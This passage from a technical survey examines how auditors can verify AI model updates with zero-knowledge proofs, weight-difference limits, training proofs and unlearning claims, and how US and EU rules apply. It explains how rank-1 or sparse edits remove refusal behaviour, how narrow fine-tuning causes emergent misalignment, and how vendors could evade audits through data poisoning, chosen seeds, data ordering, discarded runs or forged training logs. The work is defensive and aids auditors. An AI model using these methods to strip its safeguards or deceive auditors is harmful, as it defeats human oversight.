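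A vendor that wants to misbehave can choose a weight change that affects the output far more than a random change of the same norm. In the GPT-2 policy of Shang and colleagues, each feed-forward matrix, of 768 × 3,072 weights, may change by a Frobenius norm of up to 3.0. If the vendor spreads this randomly over all 2.4 million entries, each moves by about 0.002, and the change adds at most about 0.16 times the input's size to the layer's output. If the vendor puts the same norm into a change of rank 1, it adds 3 times the input's size for inputs that point in the chosen direction, about 18 times as much, which measurements on random changes would miss.

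The experiment doesn't link the limit of 3.0 to behaviour either. The honest update changed these layers by norms between 0.3 and 2.9, so the limit is just above the largest honest change. An auditor who sets limits this way can detect unusual updates, but has no reason to believe that every update under the limit is safe.

### Small edits that change how a model behaves

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but several studies have shown that small, low-rank or sparse changes can undo this training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single pattern in each model's activations controls refusal. When they removed this pattern at every layer, the models largely stopped refusing the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench test. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests.

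The experiment changed the activations, but a rank-1 change to each matrix that feeds into them has the same effect. A rank limit of 8 would therefore allow this edit. A policy that also forbids changes to the feed-forward layers, like the hospital vendor's, would rule it out but might allow other edits that weaken refusal.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, and removing one direction left some components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found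 a model's recognition of a request as harmful to be separate from its decision to refuse. So removing one direction may do less than the 2024 result suggested. This offers an auditor little reassurance under a rank limit of 8, which allows a change to affect several directions at once.

Low-rank training can also cause misbehaviour well outside the subject of its training data. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow area, such as risky financial advice, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) showed that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause this. Their misaligned models still gave coherent answers 99% of the time, so ordinary quality checks would not have flagged them.

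*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which tests how robust the phenomenon is, uses the same set-up on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A rank-1 adapter on one matrix inside this model's layers has at most about 19,000 parameters, while the model has 14 billion. A rank-8 limit on that matrix would allow the adapter, but a norm limit might exclude it, because a rank-1 change can be large and the set-up multiplies the adapter by 256. An auditor should therefore limit both rank and norm, although no published experiment shows which norm would exclude the misaligned adapters and still admit useful ones.

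This kind of fine-tuning also takes little compute. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained rank-32 adapters that make a model misbehave on narrow subjects, and each run took 20 to 75 minutes on one graphics card.

Sparse changes can have similar effects. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) looked for the parts of a model that matter for safety but not for general ability. Removing less than 1% of the model's neurons made it much easier to attack, while its accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed above 0.53. A cruder edit removed the most safety-relevant of the 4,096 components in each matrix's decomposition. This cut accuracy to 0.38, so a benchmark would probably have revealed the edit. According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), many studies have since found that removing 1% to 5% of neurons can badly weaken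 safety with little loss of general ability.

A tight sparsity limit would exclude these edits. In a model with 7 billion weights, 1% is 70 million weights, whereas Shang and colleagues tested limits of 100 and 200 weights. But a limit loose enough for reinforcement learning, which effectively changes 5% to 30% of the weights, would also allow these edits.

Models also differ in how fragile their safety training is. *Addition by Subtraction* proposes a defence that gradually removes the safety-critical neurons and fine-tunes what remains until the model behaves safely again, so that its safety no longer depends on a few neurons. If this works, a limit on weight change that is too loose for one base model could be reasonable for another, and the auditor would have to set limits for each model.

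### What a difference proof still establishes

An auditor learns much more from a limit of zero on changes to part of the model than from a small limit on changes to all of it. Suppose the vendor proves that the token embeddings and the first 24 of 48 layers are unchanged. For any given prompt, the activations after layer 24 are then identical in both models, as long as the serving arithmetic is the same. A monitor that reads those activations, such as a classifier that flags harmful requests, will therefore give the same result as before. If the model recognises harmful requests separately from refusing them, as Zhao and colleagues found, the monitor could even flag harmful requests that the updated model wrongly answers.

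The auditor doesn't need to retest the monitor on prompts it has already seen, but does need to test the model's replies again, because the changed layers can process the activations from those prompts in any way. The monitor's accuracy on the replies may also shift, since the updated model writes different text.

Freezing the last layers gives no such guarantee, since changes in earlier layers alter their inputs. Freezing the safety-critical weights isn't enough either. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* found that cheap fine-tuning could still break a model's safety training with those weights frozen.

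Whether the vendor kept to its declared kind of change is a question about weights, so a difference proof can largely answer it without behavioural tests. If the lab's licence allows only rank-8 changes to the attention matrices, a failed proof is a reason to refuse the update. A valid proof shows that the update fits the licence, but not how the vendor produced it. The licence may exist for reasons other than safety, such as to stop the lab's model being retrained into a competitor. For safety, the auditor still has to test the model, because the rank-1 changes described above would also fit such a licence.

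The proof also prevents a vendor from attaching an old safety evaluation to an unrelated model. Two models of the same shape from separate training runs have roughly unrelated weights, so the difference between them has full rank and is about 1.4 times as large as the weights themselves. Any reasonable limit excludes a difference that large. The auditor then knows that the lab evaluated a model with weights similar to those of W*, and can plan new tests around the known differences between such models.

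The pruning results suggest repeating the safety tests first, since safety can decline while general benchmark scores remain steady. Ability can also change, as it did with the tiny adapter that Sandha and colleagues trained.

These tests need not be very large to catch common misbehaviour. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* evaluated each model on 960 replies, four to each of 240 prompts. The tests would still miss rare triggers and undetectable backdoors. The difference proof limits how much the vendor could change the weights to plant one, but nobody has shown how tight that limit must be to prevent it.

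An auditor could also write the findings on refusal into the policy F. The lab could publish the refusal directions it has found in W0, and the vendor would prove that its change adds almost nothing along them. This is a linear condition on Δ and would take little extra proving work. It would block the edits that researchers already know about, but a model has several such directions, and fine-tuning can weaken refusal in other ways.

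### How US and European rules treat modified models

If the hospital vendor's summariser counts as a medical device in the United States, a significant update normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get planned updates approved in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, how they will be developed, validated and implemented, and their likely impact. The guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

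Under the December 2024 version of the FDA guidance, which the 2025 version replaced, each planned change needs its own performance test, with acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets beforehand. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. The device must keep its intended use. A significant change that is outside the plan or fails the criteria probably needs a new application. The FDA can take legal action against a manufacturer that departs from its plan.

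A limit on weight change cannot show that a device meets these criteria, because the criteria concern performance on test data. A proved benchmark score comes closer if it uses the test set in the plan. A difference proof would fit other parts of the plan. For devices that update themselves, the guidance suggests setting "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic updates, and a proved limit on weight change could be one of them. A difference proof could also show that an update changed only the parts of the model named in the plan.

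Some manufacturers get clearance by comparing their device with one already on the market. If that earlier device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version cleared before any changes under the plan. Requiring each difference proof to refer to the lab's original C0 similarly stops a series of small updates from moving the reference point.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the sources of change that the FDA's paper discusses, including updates by the outside company that supplies the underlying model. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, and the FDA asks how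 manufacturers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates.

If the supplier proves its replies against a fixed commitment to the weights, it can't change them unnoticed, and a difference proof would show the manufacturer which layers changed and by how much. The manufacturer could use this to decide how urgently to retest, but it would still have to test the finished device.

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models have duties such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than one third of the computation that went into training the original. Even then, the company has to document only its modification and the new training data.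 The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission judges each case separately.

The one-third rule uses computation as a proxy for a change in behaviour. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the Commission assumes such a change when the modification takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure, it uses one third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for others. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the original developer's later fine-tuning always counts as part of the same model, so the threshold does not apply to the original developer.

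A weight change doesn't show how much computation produced it. Averaging a model with another of the same shape takes only a few operations per weight and can change nearly every weight, while a long run of reinforcement learning can leave most BF16 weights unchanged. A difference proof therefore can't show whether a vendor is above or below the compute threshold. It also can't show whether the model meets the underlying test, a change in capabilities or risk, because that is a change in behaviour.

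The edits described above that take little compute also fall below the threshold. One H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, so a 75-minute run that produces a misaligned adapter uses at most 4.5 × 10^18 operations. Even the lower fallback threshold is about 7,000 times that. The hospital vendor could therefore change its model's behaviour substantially and remain far below the level at which the Commission would treat it as a provider. To show that it had stayed below that level, it would need evidence about the training run itself.

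## Proving how an update was computed

A regulator who accepts a training proof can work out how much computation the declared run took, because the procedure in the proof's relation includes the number of steps and the size of each batch. The proof doesn't cover any models that the vendor trained and discarded before that run.

Fine-tuning repeats one short computation thousands of times, so provers treat it as a chain of steps. For LoRA, where the base weights W0 stay frozen, the relation for step t is (leaving out the random strings):

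```
R_step = { (C0, C_t, C_t+1, CD, T, t ; W0, θ_t, θ_t+1, D) :
           C0 = Com(W0),  C_t = Com(θ_t),  C_t+1 = Com(θ_t+1),  CD = Com(D),
           batch = the examples in D that T prescribes for step t,
           g = gradient of the loss on that batch, at W0 and θ_t,
           θ_t+1 = Update(θ_t, g, t) }
```

Here θ_t contains the LoRA matrices after t steps, plus anything the optimiser keeps from one step to the next. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The gradient g gives how fast the loss rises as each trained number increases.

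### One step in numbers

A network with two weights is enough to show every part of a step:

```
Input x = 1, correct answer 4, weights w1 = 2 and w2 = 3
φ(z) = z if z is positive, otherwise 0
Loss = (y − 4)²/2,  learning rate 0.1

Forward     z = w1·x = 2       a = φ(z) = 2       y = w2·a = 6
Loss        dL/dy = y − 4 = 2
Backward    dL/dw2 = 2·a = 4
            dL/da  = 2·w2 = 6
            dL/dz  = 6, because z is positive
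            dL/dw1 = 6·x = 6
Update      w2 = 3 − 0.1·4 = 2.6       w1 = 2 − 0.1·6 = 1.4
```

The new output is 2.6 × 1.4 = 3.64, which is closer to 4 than the old output of 6.

The prover first shows that the example (1, 4) is in the committed dataset, at the position that T prescribes for this step. It then proves the forward pass in the same way as an inference, but the backward pass must reuse the same values of z and a. In a language model, the loss step is nearly as simple as it is here, because the gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted probability of each token, minus 1 for the correct token.

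The function φ needs the most care. In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the prover commits once to the sign of z, and that bit determines both whether a must be z or 0 and whether dL/dz must be dL/da or 0. If the backward pass used a separate bit, a dishonest prover could set any gradient it chose to 0. If it could also replace dL/dy = 2 with −40, it would move w2 to 11 and w1 to 14.

In a real layer the weights form a matrix W, and the forward pass computes Z = XW for a batch X. The backward pass needs two more products of about the same size. One multiplies the gradient by the transposed weights and passes the result to the layer below, and the other combines the gradient with X to give the gradient of W. Training every weight therefore takes about three times as many multiplications as inference. LoRA needs gradients only for the thin matrices B and A, not for W, so the second product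 takes little computation and the backward pass roughly doubles the work of inference. Liao and colleagues measured about this ratio in VeriLoRA. For their slowest model, each of the two passes takes roughly half of the proving time, and the update takes less than 0.2 seconds.

A vendor that trains only the last layers saves more, because the backward pass can stop at the lowest layer that changes.

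To link the steps, the verifier checks that each proof's output commitment is the next proof's input commitment, that the first input commitment opens to the prescribed starting values, and that the last output commitment is the commitment to the adapter the vendor ships. With recursion, the auditor receives one short proof for the whole run. If the vendor merges the adapter into W0, it must also prove the merge.

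### Rounding errors that carry over

At a scale of 16, the two changes in the example, 0.4 and 0.6, round to 0.375 and 0.625, so the new output is 3.61 instead of 3.64. A rounding error in inference affects only one request, because the next request starts from the same weights, but an error in training carries into the next step, which starts from the rounded weights.

Rounding affects small updates most. Sun and colleagues use a scale of 65,536, so rounding to the nearest unit erases any change below about 0.0000076. A weight that should move by 0.000005 in the same direction at each of 10,000 steps should end up 0.05 from where it started, but in the proved run it would never move. Always rounding down causes a larger error, losing half a unit per step on average, or 0.076 over 10,000 steps. The prover can avoid most of this error by storing the trained numbers with many more digits than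 the forward pass uses. In a 255-bit field, this adds little work beyond longer range checks.

Even with enough digits, the fixed-point run and an ordinary GPU run end at different weights, so the vendor has to ship the version it proved, as with inference. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang accept this for inference but not for training, where the aim is to show which operations the hardware performed. They propose proving the BF16 and 32-bit floating-point operations themselves. The GPUs would then have to give identical results on every run, which by their figures slows the training of a 7-billion-weight Llama by 1.6% to 8.2%. They have not built the system.

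### From logged checkpoints to proofs

The first practical scheme for proving a training run, *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), used no cryptographic proofs. It lets a model's owner show that they did the work of training. The trainer regularly saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) and records which examples and settings it used. A verifier loads a checkpoint, re-runs the steps that follow and compares the result with the next checkpoint. GPUs don't reproduce a run exactly, so the verifier accepts a small distance between the two sets of weights. To save time, it re-runs only the steps where the weights moved furthest.

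Zhang and colleagues (2022) forged such logs for models they had not trained, as did Fang and colleagues (2023) in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. One forgery exploits both shortcuts. The forger draws a path from a random starting point to the stolen weights and cuts it into pieces shorter than the accepted distance. With a tiny learning rate, the verifier's re-run barely moves the weights, so it ends close enough to the next forged checkpoint. The forger also adds a few genuine training steps with large changes, and the verifier re-runs those.

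Sun and colleagues raise another objection, which choosing a better tolerance would not resolve. Proof-of-learning assumes that a cheater wants to use less computation than honest training requires, but someone planting a backdoor may be willing to use more. The verifier also needs the weights and the data, which the hospital vendor won't hand over.

Zero-knowledge training proofs remove the tolerance, since only one result satisfies the equations of each step. Garg and colleagues built the first practical one in 2023, for logistic regression, a model with a single layer. When Liang and colleagues ran it on their own hardware for a model with about 1,000 weights, preparation took more than an hour, proving took 10 minutes, and the proof was 350 MB.

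In the same year, Sun and colleagues proved training steps for a network with 10 million weights in eight hidden layers, trained on small images in batches of 64. Their prover commits to the values on both sides of every φ, so it can prove the layers independently. It can then stack the matrices from many layers and steps into one array and prove all the products with a single sumcheck. Stacking 1,024 steps adds only ten rounds to the sumcheck. Proving one step in the order of training took 49 seconds. Stacking the layers cut this to 6 seconds, and stacking 16 or more steps cut it to about 0.85 seconds per step. But the prover has to keep the weights from every step in the group, and checking a group of 1,024 steps still takes over three minutes.

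Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses recursion, so the auditor's work does not grow with the length of the run. According to Liang and colleagues, Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier that also has 10 million weights, and the final check takes 0.13 seconds. The two systems' proving times differ partly because of the networks, since VGG-11 applies each weight at many positions in the image. At that rate, Kaizen would take 102 days to prove 10,000 steps.

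### VeriLoRA

Liao and colleagues extended the proofs to language models by proving LoRA instead of full training. They tested six models with 3 to 13 billion weights on one A100 graphics card, and trained adapters for only one matrix per layer, the attention matrix that produces the content passed between tokens.

The hardest function to prove is softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials. The prover writes each exponent in five digits, looks up the exponential of each digit in a table of 65,536 entries and multiplies the five results, since e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b. The protocol also uses a lookup for every matrix transposition, which seems unnecessary because a verifier that works with multilinear extensions can transpose a matrix by swapping the row and column coordinates of the random point.

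Proving one step on one training example takes from 122 seconds for the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 to 249 seconds for OPT-13B. Checking the proof takes 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. Before the first step, the prover commits to the weights, which takes another 156 to 554 seconds and produces commitments of 136 to 233 MB.

Liao and colleagues also put the slowdown at about a thousandfold, but it appears smaller in their timings. A training step for the 3-billion-weight model takes 0.89 seconds without a proof, so proving the step takes about 137 times as long. Training one example at a time uses a GPU inefficiently, so the slowdown relative to an efficient training run would be higher.

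For a run of 10,000 one-example steps on the largest model, proving would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days on one GPU. Checking the proofs would take the auditor about ten hours. Fine-tuning normally averages the gradient over several examples per step. With 64 examples per step, proving the same number of steps would take about five years if proving time grows in proportion to the number of examples. The vendor can prove steps in parallel on many machines, because the proof of each step needs only the adapter before and after it.

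VeriLoRA measures single training steps and produces a separate proof for each one, with no recursion. Its security analysis commits the prover to the base weights and to the starting values of B and A, but it doesn't state a check that each step starts from the adapter the previous step produced. Without that check, a vendor could prove 10,000 correct steps that each start from a different adapter of its choosing. An auditor could add the check by comparing commitments, which would take almost no computation.

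The prover also draws each batch itself, and the protocol does not prove how it chose the data. A vendor could use the same poisoned example in every step, and every proof would still verify.

The proof of the step itself has three smaller gaps. The protocol listing includes proofs of each layer's forward and backward pass and of the update, but not of the output layer or the loss, where a false gradient would affect the gradients of every layer below. The printed formula for passing the gradient back through a feed-forward block leaves out the residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output, so a prover that followed the formula literally would certify an update that ordinary LoRA software doesn't make. The code is public, so an auditor can check whether it closes these two gaps. The third gap is that the protocol uses plain gradient descent, while most fine-tuning uses AdamW.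 That optimiser keeps two running averages for every trained number and divides by the square root of one of them, and all of this would have to enter the committed state.

### Proving a sample of the steps

If proving every step takes too long, the verifier can ask for proofs of only some. In VeriML (2021), which covered linear models and shallow networks, the trainer committed to its intermediate states and then proved the steps the verifier picked.

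Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to do the same for the initial training of models with hundreds of billions of weights. The trainer first publishes hashes of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. During the run, its GPUs publish Merkle roots of six arrays per layer at every step, and a device that the auditor installs on the network cables records the traffic between machines. The auditor reveals which steps it wants proved only after the trainer has fixed all of this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the trainer's computing bill would rise by 2% to 10%, not counting the proofs, and that a working prototype is three years away.

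Sampling works against a trainer that cheats in many steps, but the hospital vendor needs only one false step, because a single step can replace the whole adapter. An auditor who checks 100 of 10,000 steps has a 1% chance of picking it. Requiring a proof for every step that the update's norm is within a limit would help. Honest updates are small, and the adapter has so few entries that these proofs take little computation. If the limits forced the vendor to spread its replacement over a tenth of the steps, a sample of 100 would miss all the false steps about once in 38,000 audits.

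### *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a scheme that would fill most of the gaps in VeriLoRA. The vendor's commitments include a manifest of the training settings and permitted data sources, and a public seed determines which examples go into each batch. Each step's proof covers an AdamW update, and a chain of hashes links the steps. Recursion combines the step proofs into one proof of about 4 MB that takes 0.2 seconds to check. The manifest can also cap the number of examples from each category, such as medical text, and the proof shows that the run stayed within the caps.

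The reported results are hard to believe. The description of the experiments doesn't name a base model or a specific proof system, and the introduction digresses into eavesdropping through Wi-Fi signals. The caps add up to 15,600 examples per epoch (one pass through the data), but the 10,000-step epochs in the timing results would use 640,000 examples in batches of 64. At the reported 16.8 seconds per step, the system would prove training on 7,800 tokens per second, about 70 times the speed at which FlashProve proves inference, though on up to four GPUs. The paper also gives the size of the proof as "a few million constraints" per step, which seems too small because a single attention head has to score two million pairs of tokens to read one 2,048-token example.

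The design also has a flaw in how it handles approximation errors. The proof accepts each updated number if it lies within a tolerance of the correct value, and that tolerance is at least 0.003 with the default settings. AdamW moves a number by roughly the learning rate at each step, often about 0.0001 in LoRA training. A dishonest vendor could therefore ignore the gradient and move every entry of B and A up or down by nearly 0.003 per step. Over 3,000 steps that adds up to almost 9, far more than such entries normally need to move. Taken literally, the proof would accept any adapter of the declared shape, for the same reason that the forged proof-of-learning logs passed. The verifier should accept only the exact result of a specified approximate computation.

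### Proving the result instead of the run

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, proves only a score for the final weights, not the training run that produced them. Its relation covers a single forward pass, so the proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took.

They report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds at 13 billion, with checks that take under half a second. These times are sums of separate benchmarks of each operation on made-up numbers, partly interpolated, so a complete prover may take longer. All the times are for one sequence of 512 tokens.

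| System | Model | Proving time | Checking time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation | 30 s | The whole run |
| zkDL, 2023 | Layered network, 10 million weights | 0.85 s per step in large groups | 0.2 to 0.8 s per step | Groups of steps |
| Kaizen, 2024 | Image classifier, 10 million weights | 882 s per step | 0.13 s in total | Many linked steps |
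| VeriLoRA, 2026 | LoRA on language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 s per one-example step | 1.9 to 3.7 s per step | Each step separately |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | Language models, 0.1 to 13 billion weights | 16 to 131 s in total | Under 0.5 s | The final weights' score on chosen text |

Liang and colleagues conclude from a similar comparison that their system certifies a training outcome more efficiently. That is fair, but the score can't show how the vendor reached that outcome.

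Besides the average loss, the auditor can ask for the difference in loss between two groups of patients, or for the loss on one document, where a very low value suggests that the model has memorised it. The relation can also include a committed reference model, to show that the update improved on it. Published results that Liang and colleagues cite indicate how much an update can change the loss. Adapting a model to biomedical text lowered its loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, and the same kind of adaptation raised its loss on general text from 1.19 to 1.63.

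A score on 512 tokens is a rough estimate, though. If the loss varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 2, the average has a standard error of 0.09. Reducing that to 0.03 takes about nine sequences, or 20 minutes of proving for the largest model.

Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, also skip the run but prove something closer to training. They work with models whose loss has a single lowest point, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. For these, a small gradient means that the weights are near that point, and the loss's minimum curvature gives the distance. A model with one weight and two training examples, (1, 3) and (2, 5), shows how:

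```
Loss      F(w) = ½[(w − 3)² + (2w − 5)²]
Gradient  F'(w) = 5w − 13          curvature 5, lowest point at w = 2.6

Committed weight w = 2.5:
  |F'(2.5)| = 0.5,  so w is within 0.5/5 = 0.1 of the lowest point
```

The prover computes one gradient over the whole committed dataset, however many steps the training took. The result also limits what a dishonest trainer can do by choosing its random numbers, because every honest run ends near the same weights. This limit was one of Tan and colleagues' main reasons for the design.

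Neural networks lack this property. Their loss has many low points, and at one of them a network with a hidden backdoor can have a gradient as small as that of a network without one. Fine-tuning also usually stops long before the gradient vanishes, to keep the model from memorising its data. Even for simple models, the proof doesn't show anything about the starting model. For the hospital vendor, a small gradient would be weaker evidence than a chain of proved steps from W0.

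### Poisoned data, chosen seeds and discarded runs

Even if a vendor's proof links every training step from W0 to the final adapter, covers AdamW, and shows that every batch came from a committed dataset, the vendor can still misbehave in three ways.

The vendor can poison the data. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple trigger during initial training in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, and that larger models did not need more. If a fine-tuning set of 200,000 examples contained 250 poisoned ones, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have a 29% chance of missing them all. Reading 2,400 would reduce this chance to 5%, if the auditor recognised every poisoned example on sight. The vendor would also have to show the auditor real patients' notes, which the zero-knowledge proof was partly meant to avoid.

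A trainer can also choose the random numbers, which in LoRA set the starting values of A and the order of the examples. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for some simple models, a trainer can hide a backdoor in the random starting values. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov and colleagues influenced what a model learned, and even planted triggers, only by changing the order of clean training data. In the public mode of *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the trainer publishes the seed along with its commitments, so it can try many seeds first. In the private mode, it proves only that each example belongs to the dataset, so it can pick any examples it likes within the caps.

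An auditor who supplies the seed should do so only after the vendor has committed to the data and the procedure. Deriving the seed from a hash of the commitments isn't enough, because the vendor could privately try different commitments until one produced a seed it preferred, as can happen with Fiat–Shamir challenges.

Finally, the vendor can run the training many times and prove only the run it prefers. At VeriLoRA's speeds, 20 runs of 10,000 steps without proofs would take about three days on one GPU, a tenth of the time needed to prove one of them. If scores on a safety test vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 1,000 runs will score about three points above the average. A vendor might do this innocently, to get the best model, but the published score would still be too high.

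If the vendor must register runs in advance, the auditor can see which registered runs were never finished, but can't see private rehearsals. If the auditor also supplies the seed late, the vendor can still rehearse to find a good procedure, but it can't know how the run that counts will turn out. The vendor could drop that run and register another, so the auditor should count registered runs that end without a proof.

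### Proofs about the training data

A commitment to the dataset fixes the data but doesn't show where they came from. Some proposals, like *ZKPROV*, add an outside party that knows the data's origin. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the vendor itself labels each example with a source and a licence, so the proof shows only that the vendor followed its own labels.

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, starts with a data owner, a bank that suspects a company of training a credit-scoring model on stolen customer records. Giving the records to an auditor could itself breach European data-protection law. Statistical tests of whether a model was trained on a given record don't settle the matter, because bounding their false-positive rate requires a comparable model trained without that record.

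In Sharma's protocol, the bank publishes a commitment to its records before training starts. The company commits to its training set, proves each step of gradient descent and proves, for every training example, whether it is among the bank's records. The auditor learns the size of the overlap without seeing any of the records. The membership proofs use zero-knowledge sets, a construction by Micali, Rabin and Kilian that lets the owner of a committed set prove that an item is or isn't in it without revealing the rest.

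Sharma tested the protocol only on linear and logistic regression, using credit-card data with 23 features per customer. A training step takes about 3 seconds to prove and half a second to check. Each membership proof adds 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds, so the proofs for a training set of 30,000 customers would take up about 600 MB. In the tests, the protocol found every example that came from the bank and flagged no others.

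These tests used an honest trainer, and a dishonest one could still get around the protocol. The trainer commits to the data twice, by column for the training proof and by row for the membership proof, but the protocol does not yet ensure that both commitments contain the same data. A company could train on the stolen records and put harmless ones in the second commitment. Sharma calls this the most urgent problem to solve.

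Even with a fix, the protocol would still detect only exact matches. It looks up each record by a commitment to its contents, so changing a customer's income by one dollar makes the record look new, even though the model learns practically the same thing from it. Hospital notes would be even easier to disguise, because a vendor could have another model paraphrase them before making any commitments.

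## Proving that training data were removed

Sharma's protocol deals with records that a company should never have trained on, but people also withdraw their data after training. Suppose the vendor has fine-tuned its model on a patient's notes, and she then tells the hospital that the vendor may no longer use them. European and Californian law gives her a right to have her data deleted. Deleting the notes from the vendor's disks leaves W* unchanged, and W* may have memorised parts of them. The vendor therefore needs to update the model again to remove the notes' influence, a process researchers call unlearning.

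The vendor could make three claims about this update:

- It retrained the model without her notes.
- It correctly ran a stated unlearning algorithm, which may take far less computation than retraining.
- The new weights carry no trace of her notes.

The patient mostly wants assurance that the weights carry no trace of their data, but a proof needs an exact condition, and "no trace" is hard to define precisely.

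### The same weights from different data

Retraining without a record removes its influence by construction. Designers of faster algorithms have therefore often counted an algorithm as successful if its weights end up close to weights that retraining could produce. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this definition fails, because training can reach the same weights with or without the record. A model with two weights is enough to show it:

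```
Model y = w·x + b,  now at w = 2, b = 0        learning rate 0.1
Error e = w·x + b − y        gradient for w: e·x        for b: e

Batch 1:  (1, 5) and (1, 3)     errors −3 and −1
          average gradient      w: (−3 − 1)/2 = −2     b: (−3 − 1)/2 = −2
Batch 2:  (0, 2) and (2, 6)     errors −2 and −2
          average gradient      w: (0 − 4)/2 = −2      b: (−2 − 2)/2 = −2

After either batch:  w = 2.2,  b = 0.2
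```

Suppose the patient's record is (1, 5), which is only in batch 1. After the step, nothing in the weights shows which batch the vendor used. By the definition above, a vendor that trained on batch 1 has unlearned the record without doing anything.

The same trick works on training logs like those in proof-of-learning. The vendor replaces every batch that contains the patient's notes with a clean batch that gives nearly the same update, so the log seems to show that the old model was never trained on the notes. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. A thief faking a log for a stolen model has only the final weights, but the vendor has every checkpoint and needs to fake only the steps that used the notes.

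To find a replacement, Thudi and colleagues draw many random batches from the remaining data and keep the batch whose update is closest to the recorded one. On LeNet-5, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000 images, the forged step produced weights about 10^−6 away from the recorded ones. Large batches make forging easier because the average gradient of a large random batch depends little on which records are in it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, so someone has to audit the algorithm.

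### How hard it is to forge a batch

Baluta and colleagues (2023) replied that a verifier should accept no error, because repeating a training step with the same software, hardware and seed gives an identical result. The existing forgeries could not meet that standard on the models they had targeted.

But a verifier often lacks the vendor's hardware. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, therefore measured how much honest re-runs differ. For LeNet in 32-bit arithmetic, the difference was about 10^−8 on the same graphics card and up to 10^−6 on a different model of card. Forgeries that replaced a whole batch had errors at least 10,000 times the largest hardware error, or 100 times in BF16. In BF16, replacing only one record in a batch of 100 sometimes brought the error down to the level of the hardware noise, but not consistently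 through the training run. A verifier who measures the noise first would catch the known forgeries, but one who allows for unfamiliar hardware has to accept larger errors, which makes forgery easier.

Suliman and colleagues also prove that, in fully connected classifiers, no exact forgery exists for a batch of one record. The example above suggests why. The gradient for b is e and the gradient for w is e·x, so dividing the second by the first recovers x. This no longer works when the gradients are averaged over several records. If the batch is sufficiently larger than the network's first hidden layer, infinitely many other batches give exactly the same gradient. But nearly all of them contain values that a real image can't have, since its pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid forged batch is computationally infeasible.

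If they are right, a vendor can't forge an exactly checked log. That makes logs more trustworthy, but it doesn't make it possible to prove the claim that no trace remains, because nobody knows a function of the weights that is zero exactly when a record had no influence. A test can sometimes reveal a trace, for instance if the model completes the patient's notes word for word, but a test that finds nothing is weak evidence that no trace exists.

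By contrast, a vendor can prove the claims about retraining and about running a stated algorithm, because both are exact conditions that link committed data to committed weights. Some unlearning algorithms also come with a theorem that limits how much a removed record can still affect the result. An auditor could then use a zero-knowledge proof to check that the vendor ran the algorithm, and rely on the theorem for the limit.

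### Retraining without the record

The retraining claim adds a list of removed records, U, to the training relation (again leaving out the random strings):

```
R_retrained = { (C0, C*, CD, CU, T ; W0, W*, D, U) :
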